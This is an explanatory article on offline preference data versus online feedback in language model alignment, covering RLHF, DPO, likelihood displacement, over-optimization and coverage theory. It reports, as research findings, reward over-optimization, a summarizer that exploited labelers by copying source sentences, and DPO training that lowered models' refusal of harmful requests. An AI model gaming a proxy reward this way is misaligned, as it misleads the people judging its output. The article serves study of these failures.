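# Offline preference datasets and online feedback in language model alignment

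## What are offline preference data and online feedback?

A chat assistant begins as a language model that has learned to predict the next piece of text. Its developers then adjust it so that its answers suit people better. Much of this adjustment, known as preference training, relies on somebody comparing two answers to the same question and marking the better one. Developers can collect these comparisons once and train on the stored set, which is called offline data. They can also keep collecting comparisons during training, using answers the model has just produced, which is called online feedback. The choice matters because a stored dataset stays fixed while the model changes during training.

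The unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one chosen and one rejected. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tourist asking which places to visit in Paris. One response recommends Notre-Dame, and the other advises the tourist to avoid Paris and go to the French countryside. Both come from the model in training, which researchers call the policy, a term from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a language model is one because it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. If a judge prefers the Notre-Dame response, the record contains the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, but no score or reason for the choice.

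### From a label to a training update

To turn choices into numbers, researchers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden quality, the reward r(x, y), and that the gap in reward between two responses a and b fixes how often a judge prefers a:

P(a ≻ b | x) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )

The symbol ≻ means "is preferred to", and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73 percent, and a lead of two raises it to 88 percent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance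 that one beats the other. Only the gap between rewards matters, so adding ten points to every answer about Paris changes no prediction. The model also assumes a single scale of quality, so when two judges disagree because their tastes differ, it treats the disagreement as noise.

The older way to use the labels is to train a reward model, a separate network that scores responses. Its training minimizes −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), averaged over the pairs, where y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. The loss shrinks as the network scores Notre-Dame further above the countryside. Developers then train the policy π to

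maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here E is an average over prompts x and over responses y generated by the policy. The reference model π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from the start of preference training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from π₀. It is the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over the policy's own responses, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses. The coefficient β controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

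Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, gave several reasons for the penalty. It preserves variety in the output and keeps the policy within the range where the reward model's scores are meaningful. Outside that range, the score keeps rising while true quality falls, which is called over-optimization.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the penalized objective has an exact solution:

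π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The best policy π* takes the reference model's probabilities and scales them up or down according to reward. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, so the formula is little use as it stands. But one can solve it for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x), and put that into the Bradley-Terry model. Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, averaged over the stored pairs:

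L = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) )

In the Paris example, the policy and the reference model start out identical, so both ratios are one, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. An update then makes the Notre-Dame answer more likely and the countryside answer less likely, and the update is larger when the policy's implied rewards rank the pair in the wrong order. With β at 0.1, the value Guo and colleagues used, doubling the probability of the Notre-Dame answer and halving that of the countryside answer raises the predicted chance of the judge's choice from 50 to only about 53 percent. Fitting the labels closely therefore takes very large changes in probability. The loss has no term for responses outside the stored pairs, and offline training tends to go wrong on those responses.

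### The same labels, used in two ways

When training uses a reward model, the policy generates new responses throughout and the reward model scores them, but the human labels used to train the reward model may be months old. In the original form of DPO, the policy generates no responses during training. Rafailov and colleagues considered this a main advantage, since generating text is slow and reinforcement learning is often unstable.

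Their method starts with pairs of responses sampled from the reference model itself. But they expected people to prefer reusing public preference datasets to paying for new labels, and the responses in those datasets often come from another model. In that case, they advised first training the model to imitate the chosen responses, so that the reference model at least resembles the one that produced the data.

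### Three questions behind the word "online"

Preference datasets and feedback methods differ in who wrote the responses, who judges them and where the prompts come from. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) organizes its survey of the field in much the same way, by the source of prompts, the way responses are produced and the evaluator. These can vary independently, and "online" may refer to any of them.

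InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained before ChatGPT, used preference data from several sources. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that most of the prompts came from customers trying earlier versions on a test page, and hired labelers wrote others. Most of the compared responses came from models trained on human demonstrations, and some came from later models. About 40 contractors supplied the labels. Guo and colleagues took their prompts from existing preference datasets, but their policy wrote two new responses at every training step, and a larger Google model, PaLM 2-L, judged them immediately.

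On-policy responses come from the current version of the model being trained, while off-policy responses come from an earlier version or another model. Data are offline if they stay fixed during training and online if they keep arriving. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, insist on keeping these two distinctions separate. *BPO* (2024), a paper on online alignment, treats on-policy learning as a special case of online learning. Response pairs sampled from the reference model and stored before training are offline data, but they are on-policy for the first update and off-policy after that.

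Researchers use "online" and "offline" more loosely. Guo and colleagues call ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) online because the reward model scores each new response. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) describes the same procedure as replacing an online problem about what people want with an offline problem about a proxy for it. Both descriptions are right, because the model generates new responses during training but the human judgements were collected beforehand. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues use "online" for a roughly weekly cycle in which Anthropic trained a new model each time, and they point out that this is not the usual sense.

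### Response shift, prompt shift and rater shift

Each of the three questions has its own way of going stale.

Response shift is a difference between the responses in the training data and those the model now produces. For example, the stored pairs might compare two-sentence tips about Paris, while the model, after some training, writes day-by-day itineraries with prices and opening hours. The data would then contain no comparisons between itineraries. Guo and colleagues split this shift into an initial part, present when another model wrote the data, and a gradual part that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. The preliminary imitation step in DPO narrows the initial gap but not the gradual one. Researchers also use the term "coverage" for how well the data includes the responses that the target policy would give.

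Prompt shift is a difference between the prompts in the dataset and the prompts that users send. For example, the dataset might be full of questions about sightseeing, while a user pastes in a hotel's cancellation terms and asks whether a refund is possible.

Rater shift occurs when the people who label the data judge answers differently from the people who use the model. For example, a labeler working through dozens of answers an hour may reward a travel itinerary that looks thorough, when a parent in a metro station with tired children wants a single line.

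Sampling fresh responses from the policy addresses only response shift. If the prompts and judges stay the same, any mismatch in prompts or raters remains. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only response shift and tested their models on the kind of prompt they had trained on. They suggest that giving the judging model new instructions might keep its judgments in line with changing human values, but they leave prompt shift as an open problem.

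An older experiment shows that the rater problem can persist even when new labels are collected throughout training. Ziegler and colleagues used this approach to train a model to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, yet labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 84 percent on news. The researchers suspected that some labelers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy, and concluded that the labelers were not evaluating the quality the model was meant to learn. Collecting labels during training had made quality control harder, so the researchers didn't catch the problem in time.

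Who judges the answers is a separate decision from whether to sample fresh ones. Guo and colleagues thought it technically feasible to use real users as judges, and companies have since trained models on live user reactions. Relying on a single user seemed impractical because Guo and colleagues' model needed about 256,000 samples before its behaviour visibly changed.

### Why training in rounds is only partly online

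In purely online training, the policy changes after every comparison. Updating a large model that often is expensive, so most projects work in rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) breaks a round into three steps: collect preference pairs from the current policy, train a reward model on them, and optimize the policy against that reward model. The new policy then generates the responses for the next round. This is called iterative training. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) note in a footnote to *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that such methods are strictly "only partially online".

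A batch is on-policy when the model generates it, but the model starts to change with the first update, and by the end of the round it may be learning from answers it would no longer give. The size of this lag varies widely. Guo and colleagues drew 128 new pairs at each step. Meta collected human labels for its Llama 2 chat models in weekly batches, more than a million comparisons in all, and trained five successive versions. *Llama 2* (2023), the company's report, explains that new labels were needed because the chat model's answers changed as it improved, and a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on answers unlike those it was trained on.

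Developers usually keep the old data when they collect new comparisons. Meta used about 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets throughout Llama 2's preference training, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons from about five weeks of updated models to a static set of 96,000, so less than a fifth of the total was "online" even in their own loose sense. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data available at each round but used only the latest batches for DPO.

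### A short history

Preference training of this kind began with games and simulated robots. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, trained agents from people's choices between one- or two-second video clips, and gathered the choices as training went on. When they collected every label at the start, in a side experiment with simulated judges, the agents performed poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the rallies went on without end. Ziegler and colleagues brought the approach to language models in 2019. For matching a style of writing, labels on the original model's output alone worked as well as labels collected during training. For summaries of Reddit posts, labelers preferred the model trained with labels collected along the way, 71 percent of the time according to the paper's text and 64 percent according to its results table. Collecting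 labels during training was so awkward to run and debug that the team recommended collecting them in batches in future. By 2022 OpenAI had used RLHF for InstructGPT, and Anthropic was retraining its assistant about once a week.

DPO, introduced in 2023, made preference training possible with little more than a stored dataset, and it spread quickly. Researchers soon returned to fresh sampling. Guo and colleagues added a live judge to DPO in February 2024, and that May *RLHF Workflow* (2024) gave a detailed recipe for iterative training so that groups outside the large companies could reproduce it. In July *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* described how Meta had run DPO in rounds, collecting new human labels for each. Since then the judge has increasingly been another model. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 learns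 to write plans for alignment experiments, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 stands in for the human expert, supplying written comments as well as scores. In an April 2026 survey of the field, Zhao and colleagues found that developers were increasingly chaining offline and online stages in one pipeline.

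## How can training on fixed pairs push a model off course?

A language model's probabilities for all possible responses sum to one, so making one response less likely makes others more likely. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the chosen and the rejected response, so it does not constrain how the remaining probability is spread over other responses. A model can therefore rank every pair in the dataset as labelled and still shift probability towards responses that nobody has judged.

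### A worked example

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer A a probability of 0.30, the rejected answer B 0.30, and all other answers, grouped together as C, the remaining 0.40. A and B start out equal, so their reference probabilities cancel. With β at 0.1, the loss is −log σ( 0.1 · log( π(A) / π(B) ) ). Here are three policies that training might produce:

| Policy | A | B | C | A ÷ B | DPO loss | KL divergence from reference |
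|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Improved | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.640 | 0.08 |
| Drifted | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 3 | 0.640 | 0.74 |
| Extreme | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.969 | 30 | 0.537 | 0.78 |

The improved policy gives the good answer, A, 45 percent of the time, and the drifted policy gives it only 3 percent of the time. Both policies have the same loss because A is three times as likely as B under each. The extreme policy also gives A only 3 percent of the time, but its loss is lower because B has almost disappeared. How much this matters depends on what is in C. If C consists mostly of paraphrases of A, users would notice little difference. But C could equally consist of nonsense or dangerous advice, and the stored pair contains no information about what is in it.

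*C2-DPO* (2025) shows that minimizing the loss on a pair gives one equation for two unknown probabilities, so both can fall towards zero without violating it. Contradictory labels constrain the model even less. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) describes a prompt with three possible answers and two labels that rank the first two answers in opposite orders. The loss is at its minimum when the first two answers have a probability of one half each, but also when the third answer, which nobody judged, has all the probability.

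The loss also measures progress relative to the reference model, so it can fall while the policy still ranks the two answers wrongly. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.01 and the rejected answer 0.50. A policy that gives them 0.02 and 0.40 reduces the loss from 0.693 to 0.648, but it still produces the rejected answer twenty times as often as the chosen one. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that DPO and RLHF optimize different objectives in such cases.

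### What the KL penalty does

RLHF computes the KL penalty on the policy's own responses. The drifted policy draws 96 percent of its responses from C, so the penalty directly reflects the drift. The reward model also scores these responses. If it gives A one point and B and C zero, the penalized objective is 0.44 for the improved policy and −0.04 for the drifted one.

The penalty alone is weak protection. At β = 0.1 it lowers the drifted policy's score by only 0.07 points, so a reward model that wrongly gave C two points would make the drifted policy score higher than the improved one.

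In the DPO loss, β only multiplies the log ratios of the stored responses, and those ratios don't show where the missing probability has gone. A and B are both less likely under the drifted policy than under the reference model, so log( π/π₀ ) is negative for both. Averaging it over the stored pair would give a negative estimate of the divergence, when the true value is 0.74. Measuring the true value requires sampling new responses from the current policy, which offline DPO does not do.

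*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives this as the reason DPO can produce responses outside the data while RLHF, with its penalty on fresh samples, stays within the range of the reference model. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) disputes that the DPO loss itself is the cause. Comparing only the loss terms, it finds DPO no more prone than RLHF to overrate unfamiliar responses. Like the 2024 paper, it suggests that RLHF does better because its penalty keeps the policy near the reference model.

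### Why chosen responses lose probability

The three-answer example shows that the loss allows DPO to lower the probability of both chosen and rejected responses, and this often happens in practice. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) tracked the combined probability of the two stored responses during training and found that it gradually declined, so responses outside the pair were gaining probability.

One cause is that most pairs have a single label. If ten people judged a pair and seven chose A, the loss would be lowest when the model predicted a 70 percent chance of choosing A. With β at 0.1, reaching that prediction already requires the ratio of A's probability to B's to grow about 4,800-fold. With a single label, A is chosen 100 percent of the time, so the loss keeps falling however large the ratio becomes. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and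 colleagues (2024) proved that when a flexible model is trained on pairs that share no responses, every optimum gives the rejected responses zero probability, while the chosen ones need only stay above zero. A larger β slows the approach to such a solution but does not change where training ends up.

Text shared by both responses is another cause. Suppose the chosen response is "Visit the Louvre every morning" and the rejected one is "Visit the Louvre every evening". A language model writes from left to right, so the probability of each sentence is the probability of the first four words times the probability of the last word given those four. The loss depends on the ratio of the two sentences' probabilities, and the shared first factor cancels in that ratio. Training therefore does not directly raise the probability of the shared opening, even though people may have liked it.

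Fisch and colleagues also studied a simplified model that ignores word order and gives each word its own fixed probability. Suppose its vocabulary has ten words, all equally likely at first. Either five-word sentence then has a probability of 10 in a million. Suppose training raises the probability of "morning" to 0.5, and lowers "evening" to zero and the other eight words to 0.0625 each. The chosen sentence falls to about 8 in a million, because four of its five words have become less likely. "Morning morning morning morning morning" rises to about 3 in a hundred. Fisch and colleagues prove that DPO moves this kind of model towards repeating whichever word most distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one, and that the chosen response loses probability faster when the two are similar. Real models use context and do not fail so crudely, but they also share parameters between similar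 responses.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to the way language models represent text. It uses the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log probability of the chosen responses falls even though the loss is also falling. A model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding, and has another list for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The more closely a token's list aligns with the hidden embedding, the more likely the token is. When each answer is a single token, DPO pushes the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's list. Whatever the two lists have in common cancels, and what remains may point towards a third token.

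For instance, suppose the vectors for "No", "Never" and "Yes" are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, −1). "No" minus "Never" is (0, −1). A step equal to this difference leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by one and raises that of "Yes" by one. If "Yes" and "Never" were equally likely before the step, "No" becomes less likely and "Yes" becomes more likely.

A fourth explanation is that the decline is expected after the preliminary imitation step, which makes it less alarming. After that step, the chosen responses resemble the reference model's output. The average of log( π/π₀ ) over that output can never be above zero, and it becomes negative as soon as the policy changes. *From r to Q* (2024) concludes that the likelihood of chosen responses should therefore fall, and finds little trend when training skips the imitation step. This cannot be the full explanation, because Razin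 and colleagues also found displacement in models that had not gone through that step.

### When displacement does harm

To find the simplest case in which displacement occurs, Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" gained. In other cases, harmless variants gained instead, such as the same word with a space before it. Displacement can therefore occur without long answers or conflicting examples.

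For longer responses, the researchers derived a score that measures how similar two responses are in the model's hidden embeddings. It adds up each response's embeddings, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the chosen response's sum. They then trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different levels of similarity. Chosen responses lost more probability in sets with higher scores, and gained probability in the sets with the lowest scores. Pal and colleagues (2024) had proposed that pairs only a few edits apart cause the losses, but edit distance did not predict the losses in these tests. Similarity in the model's embeddings seems to matter more than similarity in wording.

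Training a model to prefer refusals can make it refuse less often. Razin and colleagues tried to make two moderately safe models refuse more harmful requests. They sampled two responses per request from each model, ranked refusals above compliance, and trained with DPO. On the training requests, the refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT. It fell similarly on test requests. Because the models already refused often, both responses were refusals in more than 70 percent of the pairs. Training lowered the probability of one refusal relative to the other, and some probability shifted to compliant responses.

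These pairs came from the models' own output, so there was no response shift at the start of training. Sampling from the starting model once therefore doesn't protect against damage if the pairs then stay fixed. Training on only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores prevented the damage and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15 percent of the pairs still worked, but refusal rates dropped again above that level, so the remedy requires discarding most of the data.

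Most preference training does not have such dramatic results. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved general instruction following, and suggest that displacement may often be harmless in that setting, since a long answer can become less likely while equally good paraphrases become more likely.

### Over-optimization without a reward model

DPO's results can also get worse with more optimization. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They compared DPO with two other offline losses, tried seven penalty strengths (β) for each, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with those in the dataset. As the policy moved away from the reference model, its win rate rose and then fell, and the smallest model's fell soonest. With weak penalties, the best results came only a quarter of the way through the first pass over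 the data.

A formula that earlier researchers had fitted to RLHF also described these results. It expresses quality as d · (a − b · log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model and a and b are constants fitted to the data. As d grows, quality first rises and then falls, because the b · log d term keeps increasing.

In the same experiments, win rates rose at first as the chosen responses became less likely, and fell only past a certain point, so some displacement seems to accompany ordinary improvement. The decline was hard to predict from the training statistics. For DPO, neither the loss nor the model's accuracy at ranking pairs had much relation to the quality of its summaries. Developers who want to know when to stop have to generate responses and have someone judge them, even if they train entirely offline.

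### Repairs to the loss

The simplest fix is to add a loss term that keeps the chosen response likely, usually −log π(y⁺) times a weight. In the three-answer example, −log π(y⁺) is 0.80 for the improved policy and 3.51 for the other two. With a weight of 0.1, the total loss is 0.72 for the improved policy, 0.99 for the drifted one and 0.89 for the extreme one, so the improved policy now has the lowest loss. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, an added likelihood term prevented the drop in refusals, although filtering the data raised refusal rates more.

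Other methods separately adjust how strongly the loss acts on each response. The bounded loss in *Rethinking DPO* keeps the combined probability of the pair high and stable. In models that handle both images and text, *ACPO* (2026) acts mostly on the rejected response. The chosen one stays fairly steady, whereas it declines after about 1,000 steps under ordinary DPO. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) restores a regularizing term over all possible responses, which it says the usual loss oversimplifies. The full term would determine the probabilities that the usual loss leaves undetermined, but it covers too many responses to compute, so the method approximates it.

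Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces DPO's logistic curve with the squared distance between the gap in the two log ratios and a fixed target. Widening the gap past the target increases the loss, so driving the rejected response's probability to zero no longer helps. If the target corresponds to a ratio of three, IPO rules out the extreme policy. However, the loss still depends only on the gap, which is the same for the improved and drifted policies, so IPO gives them the same loss.

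Stopping at a finite gap still helps a good deal in practice. In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarize, with a Gemini model as judge. With DPO, quality peaked at about 2,000 steps and then collapsed. With the squared loss, it improved about as quickly and stayed stable. At the end of training, the average gap in log ratios was about 73 with DPO, so the odds between the two responses had shifted by a factor of more than 10³¹. With the squared loss, the gap was about 4.7, a factor of roughly 110. Chosen responses lost probability under both losses, but much less under the squared one. IPO was also less prone to over-optimization in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, where the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or none.

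A chi-squared penalty is stricter than a KL penalty about responses that the reference model rarely gives. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak because it grows only with the logarithm of π/π₀, whereas the chi-squared penalty grows with the ratio itself. If rewards range from zero to one and β is 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty can make a rare response up to about 22,000 times as likely as it is under the reference model. Adding the chi-squared penalty lowers that limit to about 11 times, give or take a constant factor. The paper's method, χPO, replaces log(π/π₀) in the DPO loss with π/π₀ + log(π/π₀) and clips extreme values.

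They tested χPO by training a one-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as judge. These are its win rates against a baseline, in percent:

| β | Passes over the data | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8 | 56.5 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3 | 56.1 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0 | 48.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7 | 50.6 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4 | 52.8 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5 | 51.6 |

With a standard setting and one pass, the two methods are about equal. χPO does better when training goes on too long or the penalty is too weak, so it partly protects against bad settings, though it also lost eight points by the fourth pass at the higher β. In the three-answer example, the new formula breaks the tie, with a loss of 0.594 for the improved policy and 0.637 for the drifted one. The extreme policy still has the lowest loss, at 0.533, because the logarithm keeps growing in size as B approaches zero.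 Huang and colleagues do prove that χPO can match any policy that the data cover well, assuming that the rewards implied by the model stay within a fixed range and that the model can represent the best policy. They also show that DPO with an added likelihood term has no such guarantee for realistic language models.

Another approach uses a reward model without online training. Fisch and colleagues trained a reward model on the stored pairs, then trained the policy so that its log-ratio gaps matched the differences in reward. These differences are finite, so a single label no longer pushes the policy toward an infinite gap. In principle the reward model can also score unlabelled responses, which would supply some of the information missing from the pairs. When the researchers deliberately skewed their data so that shorter summaries usually won, this method clearly beat both DPO and IPO. On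 ordinary data the gain was small. The best version beat the starting model 65.8 percent of the time, compared with 64.2 percent for DPO. Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, reports a larger benefit from a related method, which performed about as well as iterative DPO with roughly 42 percent less training time.

Repairs continued to appear in 2026. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), for example, looks for alternatives to the KL penalty that resist displacement. In September, *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared changing β with generating new responses during training. It trained models to turn requests about sound into settings in a strict format. Models trained with offline DPO at a low β often broke the format. An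 online method avoided this because every malformed output immediately received a score of −1. These scores were always right because a program can check a format exactly. Judges of open-ended conversation are rarely that reliable.

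## How much is fresh data worth in theory?

Theorists compare a dataset with a policy by looking at how often each would contain a given response. Let μ(y|x) be the probability that the model behind the dataset gives response y to prompt x, and π(y|x) the probability that the policy gives it. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the two, over all prompts and responses:

C = max π(y|x) / μ(y|x)

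If the two distributions are identical, C is 1. A large C means that the policy relies on responses that the data hardly contain. Suppose there are three possible answers to the tourist in Paris:

| Answer | Dataset, μ | Target policy, π | π ÷ μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museums | 0.700 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Walking tour | 0.299 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| Boat trip | 0.001 | 0.50 | 500 |

Here C is 500. Suppose a reward model is exact on the first two answers but two points off on the boat trip. Its mean squared error on the data is 0.001 × 4 = 0.004, which is too small to notice. On the target policy's answers, the error is 0.5 × 4 = 2, or 500 times as large. C is the largest factor by which mean squared error can grow between the data and the policy's answers.

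C can be far larger for real responses. If each token in a 100-token response has a probability of 0.1, the whole response has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and a policy that always gave that response would have a C of 10¹⁰⁰.

### What the data must cover

*The Importance of Online Data* proves that offline DPO has no performance guarantee without global coverage, which means that C stays below some limit for every possible policy, including bad ones. The paper assumes that the reference model wrote the dataset. With global coverage, DPO falls short of the best penalized objective by at most about C · √ε, where ε is the mean squared error of its implied rewards on the data.

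The proof uses three responses, but the reference model gives only two of them. Unlike in the earlier three-answer example, the implied rewards are almost exactly right. Suppose the best policy gives the reference model's two responses probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, β is 0.1, and DPO's implied rewards are 0.01 too low for both. The error multiplies each probability by exp(−0.01/0.1), or about 0.905. The two probabilities now add up to 0.905, and the third response gets the remaining 0.095. Since the reference model never gives that response, the KL divergence is infinite and the objective is minus infinity. A real language model gives every response some probability, so the divergence would be finite, though possibly huge.

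RLHF avoids this because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own responses. Suppose the reward model's scores always lie between −R′ and R′. The reference model's KL divergence from itself is zero, so its penalized score is at least −R′. The best policy must do at least as well, and its penalized score is at most R′ − β · KL. Its KL divergence from the reference model therefore cannot exceed 2R′/β. The data need to cover only the policies within that distance, a weaker condition known as local coverage.

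The bound can still be loose. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20, which is the divergence of a policy that always gives a response the reference model gives once in 485 million tries. The argument also depends on bounded scores. Developers often clip or normalize a reward model's scores, but nothing comparable limits DPO's implied rewards.

"Online" in this theorem has the looser sense of fresh responses with old labels. The paper tests this with HyPO, a method that trains on stored pairs with the DPO loss but computes a KL penalty on fresh, unlabelled responses. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model that summarized Reddit posts, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4 percent under DPO to 50.5 percent and lowered the divergence from 69 to 49. HyPO still did worse than full RLHF, so the penalty probably accounts for only part of RLHF's advantage.

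Offline data may also contain more information than DPO extracts. Huang and colleagues argue that over-optimization is due at least partly to a poor algorithm, rather than entirely to missing information. Their guarantee for χPO needs good coverage only of the policy one hopes to match, so the need for global coverage is a weakness of DPO and similar losses, not of offline learning in general.

### How coverage improves between rounds

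Those results treat coverage as fixed, but in iterative training it changes because the policy generates the next batch. Kim and colleagues analyze DPO when each round uses new pairs from the latest policy, with no special effort to explore. They find that a large enough batch moves the policy closer to the target. Its responses then cover the target's better, which makes the next batch more informative.

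Their theory uses linear softmax policies. Each response has a fixed list of numbers, called features, and training learns one weight per feature. The weights raise or lower the reference model's probabilities:

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( θ · φ(x, y) )

Here φ is the list of features and θ is the list of weights. A comparison between two responses with the same value of a feature gives no information about that feature's weight. Kim and colleagues therefore define coverage as the smallest number C for which the target's feature variance is at most C times the sampling policy's in every direction. C is never larger than the ratio defined above.

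If the policy's weights lie at a distance r from the target's, C is at most e^(2r). A distance of 3.45 allows a C of about 1,000, half that distance allows about 32, and at distance zero C is 1. Leaving out constants and the number of features, a round with n labelled pairs brings the squared distance down to about R² · C / n, where R is the largest distance that the theory allows at the start. Here is what this formula gives for R = 3.45 and 120,000 pairs per round, if C is as large as it can be:

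| Round | Distance before | C | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.45 | 1,000 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 1.9 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 0.014 | 1.03 | 0.010 |

The first round improves coverage the most, and the other two mainly add precision. The three rounds use 360,000 pairs in total. Kim and colleagues prove that a learner that sees only pairs from the starting model needs at least about C/ε² pairs in the worst case, where ε is now the remaining distance. With C = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, that is 10 million pairs.

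Their general formula for on-policy training is the larger of R²/ε² and C · ln(R/ε), ignoring constants and further logarithms. In this example the two terms are about 120,000 and 5,800, so quoting only the second would greatly understate the data needed. As ε shrinks, both the offline and on-policy totals grow in proportion to 1/ε², and the offline total approaches C/R² times the on-policy total, or about 80 times here. For an error of 0.5, the totals are about 4,000 offline and 1,900 on-policy. Fresh sampling helps most when initial coverage is poor and the developer wants high precision.

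These figures show how the totals scale, not how many labels a project would need. The constants left out of the on-policy bound come to more than 2,000, and the bound grows at least with the square of the number of features.

The theory also suggests how to spread labels over the rounds. The number of labels needed to shrink the distance r by a given fraction is proportional to C/r². With C = e^(2r), C/r² is 84 at a distance of 3.45, 7 at a distance of 1, and 10,000 at a distance of 0.01. A developer should therefore collect large batches at the start and the end, and smaller ones in between.

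Kim and colleagues also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, with a larger reward model as judge. On-policy DPO improved quickly over five rounds, while offline DPO levelled off early and got worse after its first pass over the data. However, the on-policy model received newly labelled pairs in every round, while the offline model reused the pairs from the first round. The experiment therefore does not separate the benefit of fresh responses from that of more labels, and it does not test the predicted saving.

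### Planning the comparisons in advance

Good coverage can also come from a source other than the policy. Kim and colleagues prove that two rounds are enough if half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a distribution worked out before training. This distribution is an optimal design, a tool from the statistics of experiments, which weights prompts and responses so that the least certain prediction about a response is as precise as possible. The first round produces a policy with good coverage, and the second makes it precise. The number of labels needed depends on the number of features and the desired error, but no longer on C.

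Developers could collect the designed half before training starts, so well-chosen offline comparisons could provide much of the benefit of online feedback. But the method requires knowing every response's features and computing a separate design for every prompt, which nobody can do for the space of all possible texts.

### Answers the model never gives

A policy can learn from its own responses only if some of them are good. If the policy gives the best answer with a probability of one in a million, 10,000 pairs of its responses have about a 2 percent chance of containing that answer.

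*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves this using an example with only two possible answers. For small β, the reference model in the example rarely gives the better answer, and online DPO can remain well short of the best policy for ½ · exp(1/(8β)) comparisons. That is about 6 comparisons at β = 0.05, 134,000 at β = 0.01 and 36 billion at β = 0.005. Because a smaller β lets a model move further from its starting point, the problem is most serious for developers who want it to move far.

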